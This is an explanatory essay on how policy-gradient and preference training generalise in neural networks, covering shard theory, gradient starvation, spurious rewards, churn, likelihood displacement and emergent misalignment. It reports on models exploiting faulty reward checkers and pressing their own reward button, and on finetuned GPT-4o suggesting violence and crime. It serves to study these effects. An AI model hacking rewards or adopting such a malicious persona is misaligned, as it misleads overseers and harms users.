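Another commenter thought this was wrong, and described a network in which a single weight determines how hard the agent tries to get reward. Backpropagation computes a gradient for that weight like any other, and the gradient should point towards trying harder. The commenter accepted that a higher weight wouldn't tell the agent *which* actions bring reward, and that the algorithm can't reinforce actions the agent has never tried. Another participant defended what Pope seemed to mean, which was that without unlimited exploration, an untried action can become more likely only as a side effect of how the network generalises.

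The vote formula supports different people here, depending on what Dai's "answer" is inside the network.

Suppose a component that is already running predicts that picking up trash will bring reward. If its weight toward that action is 0, it is in the same position as B. When the robot picks up the trash for some other reason and the outcome is good, the component's weight rises by 0.378. The agent didn't have to try the thought out first, so Dai and the commenter are right. A component that predicts the wall will be blue after the robot picks up the trash gains the same amount, which fits Turner's point that the update doesn't single out thoughts about reward.

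If the component isn't running, then like D it isn't strengthened. Pope is right about this case, except that gated units and GELU leaks let some inactive units change.

The component might also be running but vote for an action the robot rarely takes, such as pressing its own reward button. If that action has a probability of 0.1%, the component's average vote is 0.001. Each time the robot does something else and gets a good outcome, the component's weight falls by 0.001. But if the robot presses the button once, with an equally good outcome, the weight rises by 0.999. The commenter expected an agent that once considered trying harder for reward to get hooked. The formula supports this prediction if considering it leads the agent to press the button.

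Finally, a language model may write its answer in its reasoning. Written words are actions that the model samples at random, so the rule about untried actions applies to them directly. If the model always writes "bad", the algorithm has no sample of "good" to reinforce. Pope's reply is therefore much stronger for written reasoning than for computation within a single run of the network, where a continuous lean towards "good" has a gradient even if it never changes the decision.

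Experiments on faulty reward checkers support the rule about untried actions. For a component that votes for only one action, the average change per visit is proportional to that action's probability times its average advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a test by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing a certain trigger. The loss in the model's real accuracy tracked the same product, the trigger's advantage times how often the model used it at the start. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage was too low.

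### Gradient starvation

Turner gave the commenter a different answer from Pope's. He argued that even if the network contains a direction that amounts to caring more about reward, shallower rules learned earlier may have left little gradient along it. His example was an agent with a simple habit of grabbing and licking any lollipop in front of it. The agent already takes the rewarded action, so thinking about reward would hardly improve its behavior.

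In the vote model, this is the case where A's weight is 5. B still votes for the right action, but a reward adds only 0.011 to its weight. The advantage also shrinks. If L earns 1 and the algorithm has learned to expect 0.989, the advantage is 0.011, so B gains about 0.0001 at a learning rate of 1.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that features present in most examples of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units to separate two classes of points in a plane, whose horizontal and vertical positions were both informative. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both positions. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the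 classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

Once the network can classify an example correctly from its horizontal position, that example contributes very little gradient, and the network needed that gradient to learn to use the vertical position. Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when the features are coupled and differ in strength. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, though they also report the effect in ordinary image classifiers. Penalizing large logits, which stops the network from becoming so confident, restored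 the curved boundary.

These results about classifiers should carry over to policies reasonably well, because a classifier's update has the same form as a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 for the correct label. But starvation lasts only while the shallow rule keeps working. Suppose that on some input A is inactive while B and C still run. The probability of L drops to 0.378, and if the policy picks L and is rewarded, B gains 0.622, more than it gained in the original example.

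How often that happens depends on the training environment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also objected to Turner's essay, argued that incomplete exploration wouldn't lead an agent to learn "complete the task" instead of "get reward" unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Whenever they differ, a habit of completing the task can fail to earn reward and a component that tracks reward can be strengthened, provided that the agent sometimes takes the rewarded action.

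The commenter called starvation a real reason, but much more contingent than Pope's, and expected that somebody could design a training schedule to get around it. Turner then conceded most of the point about gradients. He expected, although he was very uncertain, that if a reward-seeking structure were present, training would reinforce it until it had substantial influence. But he mostly thought it wouldn't be present, and that assumption fails for pretrained language models.

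### Rewards from a coin flip

If a coin flip decides the reward, no action is better than any other. Every covariance is then zero, so no component should be strengthened on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Spurious Rewards*, and some became much better at mathematics.

The training algorithm was GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Shao and colleagues kept the questions and settings the same and changed only the rule for handing out rewards. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and improved under every rule:

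| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

GRPO subtracts the group average, so the coin flips penalise about as many answers as they reward. Most of the answers are correct in both cases, so rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to explain why the coin flips helped.

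Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model wrote Python code while solving problems, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28% of the rest. During coin-flip training, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, so the habit does seem to help. But its increased use probably explains only part of the 21-point gain from training. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 95.6% would have brought the overall score to about 59%, an increase only about half as large as the actual gain.

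Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, to explain why random rewards would make a habit more common. GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of answers, and clipping stops it from moving a token's probability much more than 20% away from where it started. With random rewards, the pushes up and down on a token's probability normally cancel. But if the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes up but not pushes down, so on average it moves back down. The reverse happens if the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

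The upper and lower clipping limits affect a likely token differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token that starts at 50% has reachable limits at 40% and 60%. Tokens the model already tends to write therefore become more likely, regardless of the rewards.

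When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, rewards assigned by coin flip no longer reliably improved the model, though its performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The June 2025 version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents the clipping bias as the explanation.

If they are right, the Python habit grew because it was already common, and the reward played no part in selecting it. An observer who knew only that the habit was active and shaped the answers would have credited the reward with strengthening it.

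### The dispute over memorised answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model's training data had included the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem word for word. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made its performance much worse.

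They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low. The untrained model did much better without the chat template, the fixed wording that marks a text as a conversation, and most of its apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. This is all compatible with the clipping explanation, which Wu and colleagues use themselves. They argue that clipping mainly amplified memorised answers, because the model already gave them a high probability.

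Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy carried over. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Amplifying or damping particular units in these layers raised or lowered the score on contaminated tests, which is good evidence that the units matter. The exact location is less certain, because copying activations from earlier layers also worked well. Yan and colleagues also treated every question whose answer went from wrong to right as memorised, so their method couldn't easily have revealed a different cause.

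In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations. When they trained the same Qwen model with rewards decided by coin flips, it often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of the earlier result. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

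That calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because it compares typical sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part is noise that largely cancels over time, while a bias adds up. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in a single sample equals the accumulated noise after about 17², or roughly 290, independent samples. The conflicting training runs are a more serious problem for the explanation.

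Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination explains the gains from random rewards, and report gains in other models too. One of these, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. But they also report signs of contamination on this test in both the original Llama model and its teacher. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen-Math model, also possibly contaminated, did not make similar gains. This suggests that having seen the test isn't enough to produce the gains, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

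Their own proposal is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage, defined as the advantage that correct answers should have received but didn't. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the expected damage is 4 units, and if 14 are correct it is 1.75. But in both cases correct answers lose all the advantage an accurate checker would have given them, because a coin flip gives them none on average, however strong the model is. This may explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why their scores rise.

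These explanations still conflict. Under all of them, though, the coin flips carried no information about which habits or answers to strengthen, and their effect depended on what the model was already likely to write.

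## Why does an update change behaviour in situations never visited?

The simplest reinforcement-learning programs store the policy as a lookup table, with a row for every situation and an adjustable number for every action. When such a program receives a reward for picking up a paper cup in the kitchen, the algorithm changes the numbers in the row for that situation. All the other rows stay the same, including the row for the same cup in the hallway. The program has to learn every situation separately, which would not work for a robot with a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same picture twice.

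A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, rather than a separate table row for each, so an update that improves its behaviour in the kitchen can also change what it does in the hallway, or in a building it has never entered. Engineers depend on this, since training would otherwise be useless outside the training examples. It also means that knowing which weights an update changed isn't enough to know in which situations the network's behaviour will change.

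### The kernel

Suppose the policy has just taken an action in one situation, and an engineer wants to know how the update will affect some action in a second situation. Every weight has a slope there too, for the log probability of that second action. If the weight changes are small, their effects add up:

change in log probability ≈ sum over all weights of (change in weight × slope in the new situation)

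The policy-gradient rule gives each weight's change as the learning rate times the advantage times the weight's slope in the visited situation. Putting this into the sum gives:

change in log probability ≈ learning rate × advantage × kernel

kernel = sum over all weights of (slope in the visited situation × slope in the new situation)

The kernel, which is the inner product of the two gradients, is the only part of the formula that depends on how the two situations are related. A good outcome in the first situation makes the action in the second more probable if the kernel is positive and less probable if it is negative. In a lookup table, each number affects only one situation, so the kernel between different situations is always zero.

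This time, the cleaning robot's policy has no hidden units and three input features: "paper cup", "on the floor" and "toy". Each feature has one weight to the "grab" logit and one to the "leave it" logit. All the weights start at 0, so both actions have a probability of 0.5 in every situation. The robot meets a paper cup on the floor, with features (1, 1, 0), and grabs it. The outcome is better than expected, and the learning rate times the advantage is 1.

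The error signals are 0.5 for grabbing and −0.5 for leaving. The weights from "paper cup" and "on the floor" to grabbing therefore rise by 0.5, and their weights to leaving fall by 0.5. The weights from "toy" stay at 0, because that feature was off.

| Situation | Features | Kernel | Probability of grabbing after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the floor (visited) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.881 |
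| Toy on the floor (never visited) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Toy on a shelf (never visited) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The toy on the floor shares one feature with the cup. That feature's two weights contribute 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × −0.5 to the kernel, which add up to 0.5. The toy on the shelf shares no features with the cup, so its kernel with the cup is zero.

Only the weights of active features changed, so the slogan is true here. Yet the robot now grabs toys off the floor 73% of the time, although it has never seen one. The slogan would therefore mislead anyone who took it to mean that the update affects only the situation in which the reward came.

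The change is useful generalisation if the toy is litter, but interference if it belongs to a child. Interference is an unwanted change in behaviour on one input caused by training on another. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because the update contains no information about toys.

The update leaves the probability of grabbing the toy on the shelf unchanged only because this policy has no biases, which every situation would share. If each logit had a bias, the same update would raise the probability of grabbing to 0.953 for the cup, 0.881 for the toy on the floor and 0.731 for the toy on the shelf.

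In a network with hidden layers, a weight still contributes to the kernel only if it has a slope in both situations. For a weight into or out of a ReLU unit, the unit must be on both times. To a first approximation, an update therefore changes behaviour in a new situation only through parts of the network that were in use at the time of reward and are in use again. This is probably the most defensible version of the slogan as a claim about behaviour. But parts that were off at the time of reward can still pass the change on, as the approval unit did in the earlier example.

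### Turner's footnote and the reply from shard theory

In the same footnote to his 2022 essay, Turner explains that his talk of reinforcing thoughts comes down to the way a network's current weights shape the effect of each update. He adds that the neural tangent kernel gives the "local mapping from gradient directions to behaviors". The neural tangent kernel is the standard name for the inner product above, though researchers usually calculate it from the gradients of a network's raw outputs, before the softmax.

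Turner's example is someone who already runs from wolves and then gets frightened by a bear. The update can teach this person to run from large furry animals in general, because the person already has the concepts it needs. He also suggests that the kernel adapts during training, so that a network becomes quicker to learn behaviours similar to those it already has.

A shard theorist can therefore reply that reinforcement was always meant to generalise. In the pizza story, credit assignment makes decisions more likely in *similar* situations, and Turner expects computations about putting trash away to activate in a broad range of situations. A trash shard that responded only to the trash in the training data would explain very little. On this view, the robot's new response to toys on the floor is ordinary reinforcement.

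That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theory predicts no change elsewhere, but it leaves open what counts as "similar". Someone forecasting the robot's behaviour will probably judge similarity by meaning, and would group a toy on the floor with a toy on a shelf. The kernel compares slopes, and it grouped the toy on the floor with the cup. A forecast therefore needs the network's measure of similarity, which depends both on what the network was computing when the reward came and on what it will compute in the new situation.

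### Where the approximation fails

The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. In the robot example, it predicts that the log probability of grabbing the cup will rise by 1, which would take the probability from 0.5 to an impossible 1.36. The actual rise is 0.57, because the softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1. With a step ten times smaller, the predicted rise is 0.1 and the actual rise is 0.095. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) includes in its version of the formula a remainder that grows with the square of the learning rate.

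Hidden units cause further errors. Suppose a ReLU unit has a pre-activation of −0.1 in the new situation. Its slope there is zero, so its incoming weights contribute nothing to the kernel. But if the unit was on in the visited situation, the update may have increased its weight from a feature that both situations share. If this raises the pre-activation in the new situation by 0.3, to 0.2, the unit turns on, which the formula doesn't predict.

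Both errors are small if each step is small. Over a long training run, a bigger problem is that the kernel depends on the weights, which change during training. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable, and they report checking this for an image classifier and for language models. The assumption is reasonable for short finetuning runs, but much less safe for an agent that starts from random weights and trains for millions of steps.

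The optimiser also matters, since Adam's rescaling can give a weight with a small product of slopes more effect than it has in the plain sum.

### Policy churn

A single update can change a game-playing agent's behaviour in many states. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. Both agents estimate the value of each action and prefer the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each network with its own copy from one update earlier and measured the share of states in which the preferred action had changed. The average was about 9% for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, even though DoubleDQN learns from only 32 examples per update. At roughly this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

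Few people in the field expected updates to change behaviour so widely. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

The figure overstates how much the network's outputs changed. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99, a shift of 0.02 is enough to swap their order, but it would barely change a softmax policy using the same values. A training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn substantially. The states also came from the agent's store of past experience, so the agent had met them before, though very few can have been among the 32 examples used in the update. The result is strong evidence that updates affect behaviour beyond the examples they use, but only indirect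 evidence about situations an agent has never met.

Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when they kept the training data fixed, and also when they replaced the agent's moving targets with the returns it had received. It fell sharply only when they froze part of the network so that the remaining learning was linear. A linear policy also shares weights between situations, as the robot's did, so sharing alone doesn't seem to produce this much churn. They propose that churn comes from noisy updates combined with a deep network in which any update can affect every state. In a small game called Catch, an exact calculation using a table reached the best policy after changing the preferred action in a total of only 9% of states.

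Much of the churn made no difference to the score. In Pong, the preferred action kept changing in about 5% of states per update even after the agent had stopped improving. Some churn was useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. Most agents still learned well without deliberate random exploration, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn.

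Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's output on states outside the training batch. They derive it as a kernel multiplied by an error term, plus a remainder, which is a slightly different form of the formula above. They also found churn in PPO, where it undermines clipping, a safeguard that GRPO also uses. Clipping applies only to the states in the current batch. If one batch raises the probability of an action in the kitchen by 15%, and a later batch from the hallway raises it by another 10%, clipping does not prevent the total rise in the kitchen from reaching 26.5%, which is above the usual limit of 20%.

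A remedy called CHAIN takes a second batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on them. PPO scored higher with the penalty in most tests on simulated robots. The gains were large for bigger networks. When the network was four times the usual width, the penalty raised a four-legged robot's score from 3,014 to 4,917 and a humanoid's from 2,998 to 4,831.

This can be reconciled with the finding that churn helps exploration. Schaul and colleagues also found that agents kept most of the benefit when the network choosing the actions was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, so DQN-style agents apparently have far more churn than they need for exploring.

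The penalty in CHAIN pushes the kernel between different states towards zero, whether the spillover would have been helpful or harmful. At full strength, it would turn the network into something like a lookup table. The higher scores suggest that, in these tasks, some of the spillover did more harm than good.

Later work shows how much the kernel can change. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents on one task after another and calculated the kernel for every pair in a sample of states. The rank of the resulting matrix, which is roughly the number of states whose outputs the network can adjust independently, gradually fell. As it fell, the gradients for different states became more alike and churn got worse. If almost every state has the same gradient, a robot can't learn to grab cups without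 also learning to grab toys. A version of the churn penalty for sequences of tasks slowed this decline and did better than related methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* describes the same decline and addresses it by changing the architecture to combine the trainable path through the network with a fixed one.

Because the rank fell, an engineer who measured the kernel early in training and used it to make forecasts later would have underestimated how far each reward's effects spread.

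### Answers the model never gave

A language model can answer a single prompt in an enormous number of ways, and training samples only a few of them. The kernel also relates different answers to the same prompt, so an update on one answer changes the probability of others the model has never produced.

Ren and Sutherland introduce the idea with a classifier of handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability that it will label a 9 as a 4, because the network processes the two shapes similarly. Digits that look very different from a 4 are hardly affected. In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren compares an update to a force. The gap between the network's prediction and the training target provides the force, and the similarity between the training example and another example determines how much of the force reaches the other example. A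 third factor accounts for the softmax.

Ren and Sutherland then finetuned small language models on 5,000 preferred answers to user prompts. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the updates have the same form, as they do for classifiers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probabilities of other answers to 500 of the prompts:

- Paraphrases of the preferred answer became more likely at first and less likely later. So did the rejected answers, and even unrelated English sentences.
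- Random strings of words became less likely throughout.
- Preferred answers to *other* training prompts kept becoming more likely, even as replies to the wrong question.

The early rises fit the kernel account, since all of these answers are ordinary English and share a lot of processing with the trained ones. Later, the trained answers were already likely, so they produced weaker updates, and their growing share of the probability left less for everything else. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the last result may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

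They also found that the models treated all the answers written by ChatGPT as very similar to one another, regardless of meaning. This is direct evidence that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a reader's, which weakens any forecast based on the ordinary sense of "similar situations". The same problem arises between prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. The next section describes how narrow training can change a model's character much more widely.

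Penalties have less intuitive effects. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each answer has its own separate logit. The model gives the third answer, and the outcome is worse than expected. If the learning rate times the advantage is −1, the update lowers the third logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by that answer's current probability, 0.9 and 0.09. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer loses more than half of its probability, although the model did not give it.

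When training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, the most likely answer gains probability and most of the others lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They observed it in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability moved to whatever the model was already most likely to write. The log probability of that text rose from −113 to −63, a larger gain than the preferred answers had made during ordinary finetuning.

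They also finetuned the model on the rejected answers before starting DPO, so that DPO would no longer penalise very unlikely text. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

### When the preferred answer loses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, where DPO makes the preferred answer less likely. They trained three models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, using one prompt and one pair of answers at a time. The table gives the average probability of the preferred answer before training and at its lowest point.

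| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes |

The change in the last row is harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. In the other rows, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

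A small example shows how this can happen. A language model calculates each word's logit as the inner product of the word's vector and a vector for the current context. Suppose the word vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", and the context vector is (−1, 2). The logits are then 3, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

DPO moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). After one full step the context vector is (0, 3), and the logits are 3 for "No", 0 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 1 to 3, as intended. But the probability of "No" has fallen to 49%, and that of "Yes" has risen from 9% to 49%. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancelled most of the negative meaning they share, and what remained pointed towards "Yes". In a real model the word vectors change too, which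 helps the preferred word, but Razin and colleagues show that this doesn't always make up for the loss.

In the debate under Turner's essay, one participant conceded that generalisation could make an untried action more likely as a side effect. In these experiments, that side effect could be larger than the intended effect.

Likelihood displacement can also make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the drop to pairs of answers that the model represents too similarly, and removing those pairs from the training data prevented it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect as the same phenomenon, and argues that a modified optimiser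 reduces it. However, the small examples suggest that the two differ. In the squeezing example the answers shared only the softmax, while "Yes" gained because its vector pointed in the same direction as the update.

DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, and its training answers often come from a source other than the model being trained. In reinforcement learning the model samples its own answers, so penalties fall less often on very unlikely text. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether displacement still occurs in reinforcement learning. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model. Every correct answer had a positive advantage, so if the slogan were right,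 all of them should have become more likely. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely.

The penalties for wrong answers were largely responsible for the small gains in the likelihood of correct ones. When Deng and colleagues kept only the positive updates, the likelihood of correct answers usually rose much more. Where the gains had been smallest, the wrong answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalised the correct steps in those answers too.

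Under the kernel formula, a rewarded answer can become less likely after an update. If four of the eight answers are correct, the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Suppose a correct answer has an average kernel of 0.6 with the four correct answers, including itself, and 0.7 with the four wrong ones. The total effect on its log probability is the learning rate times (4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.7), or −0.4 times the learning rate. The answer's own reward raises its probability, but the combined effect of the other seven answers lowers it by more.

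Dropping the penalties altogether lowered a Qwen model's average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did the most damage worked better than either.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked the effect in models trained to answer questions using a search engine. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses fell between about steps 60 and 120 while the average reward was still rising. Both can happen at once because there are many ways to write a correct response, and individual correct responses can become less likely while their combined share grows. After step 120, the likelihood fell steeply, the gradients became very large and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response,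 so the penalty for a wrong final answer also applied to a good first step.

Training stayed stable when the researchers added a penalty that applies only to the responsible tokens in responses that have become less likely. This supports their diagnosis, although such a penalty might also suppress instability with another cause.

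## How far does narrow training spread in a language model?

The cleaning robot's policy had three input features, each with its own weights. A language model represents far too many features for each to have its own weights, so many of them have to share units, as politeness and flattery did in the earlier example.

A layer with two units can hold three features if each feature is a direction across both units, which researchers call superposition. For example, the directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. Suppose the model takes an action when only the first feature is present, and a good outcome follows. With the error signal of 0.378 from the earlier examples, the weight from unit 1 to that action rises by 0.378, and the weight from unit 2 stays the same. If the second or third feature later appears alone, unit 1 has an activation of −0.5,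 so the action's logit is 0.189 lower than it was before the update.

Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time and a large layer has room for very many directions that barely overlap. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the same update would shift another feature's effect by only about 0.01. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) described the activations in one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o using a dictionary of 2.1 million directions. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so this figure is only a rough indication of scale, not a count of the model's features.

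The side effects in the experiments below have a common theme. This suggests that they arise because many contexts use the same feature, since random overlap should produce many small, unrelated side effects.

### One feature, many contexts

A model that learns to predict text has to infer what kind of person wrote it, because a careful doctor and a fictional villain would finish the same sentence differently. A feature that represents the kind of author is useful in almost every document, so if training on one topic strengthens that feature, the model's answers on other topics change too.

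Suppose a chat model chooses between a good and a bad answer to every question. On questions about cars and medicine, the bad answer's logit is 3 below the good answer's, so the model gives bad advice 4.7% of the time. Training on bad car advice can change this rate through two weights, both starting at 0. The first controls how active a "reckless adviser" feature is on all questions, and increasing it by 1 raises the bad answer's logit by 2 relative to the good answer's. The second controls a rule for car questions only, and increasing it by 1 raises the bad answer's relative logit by 1 on those questions.

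Gradient updates move the two weights in proportion to their slopes, 2 and 1. By the time the bad answer leads by 3 on car questions, the reckless-adviser weight has reached 2.4 and the car weight 1.2, so the reckless adviser contributes 4.8 of the 6 points gained. On medical questions the car rule is off, but the reckless adviser still contributes 4.8 points, so the model gives bad medical advice 86% of the time without having trained on any medical questions.

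If each unit of the reckless-adviser feature added only 0.5, the same training would bring the rate of bad medical advice to just 14%. The spread depends on how strongly the existing feature already favoured the trained answer, because that strength affects both how fast the weight grows and how much each unit of growth changes the model's answers.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes the users had not asked for. The training was supervised, meaning the model learned to imitate those answers. The finetuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humans. This effect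 is called emergent misalignment, and Betley's group published a later paper on it in *Nature* in January 2026.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control groups that did not show the effect. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code where the requests gave a harmless educational reason. The second control is more informative because those models also learned to write insecure code, so the spread seems to depend on what the code implies about the person writing it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

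Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model can become misaligned without being trained on bad code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and finetuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked the finetuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in every area caused misalignment, and correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked how to make money quickly, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

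These runs were also supervised, so the model might have copied traces of a malicious character from the wording of the training answers. A single-number reward can't describe a character, so Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In four areas, one grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on, in many cases substantially. They also became less coherent, so the researchers measured each run at its last checkpoint with under 5% incoherent answers.

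Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Safety training made little difference to GPT-4o in the supervised runs, but under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. This difference supports their conclusion. A model's initial behavior should matter more in reinforcement learning, which can't reward actions the model never tries. Training that scores only final answers can also change the model's unscored reasoning text.

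### The feature behind the change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They trained it on text similar to GPT-4o's original training data, then looked for features that became more active after finetuning on bad answers. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

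The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those examined. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm.

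This is good evidence that the feature influences the behaviour and that it existed before the finetuning. It is weaker evidence that the feature was active when training began, which must be true for the slogan to hold. The toxic persona was among the 100 features whose activity increased most on the training examples, but that comparison doesn't show how active it was at the start. A dictionary built from the original model's activations can only describe changes in terms of features that were already there, so this method could easily miss a new one.

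OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features whose activations fell most during training. The one that fell most seems to represent the model's usual assistant character. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no loss of coherence. Turning such features down in the original model did much less to cause misalignment.

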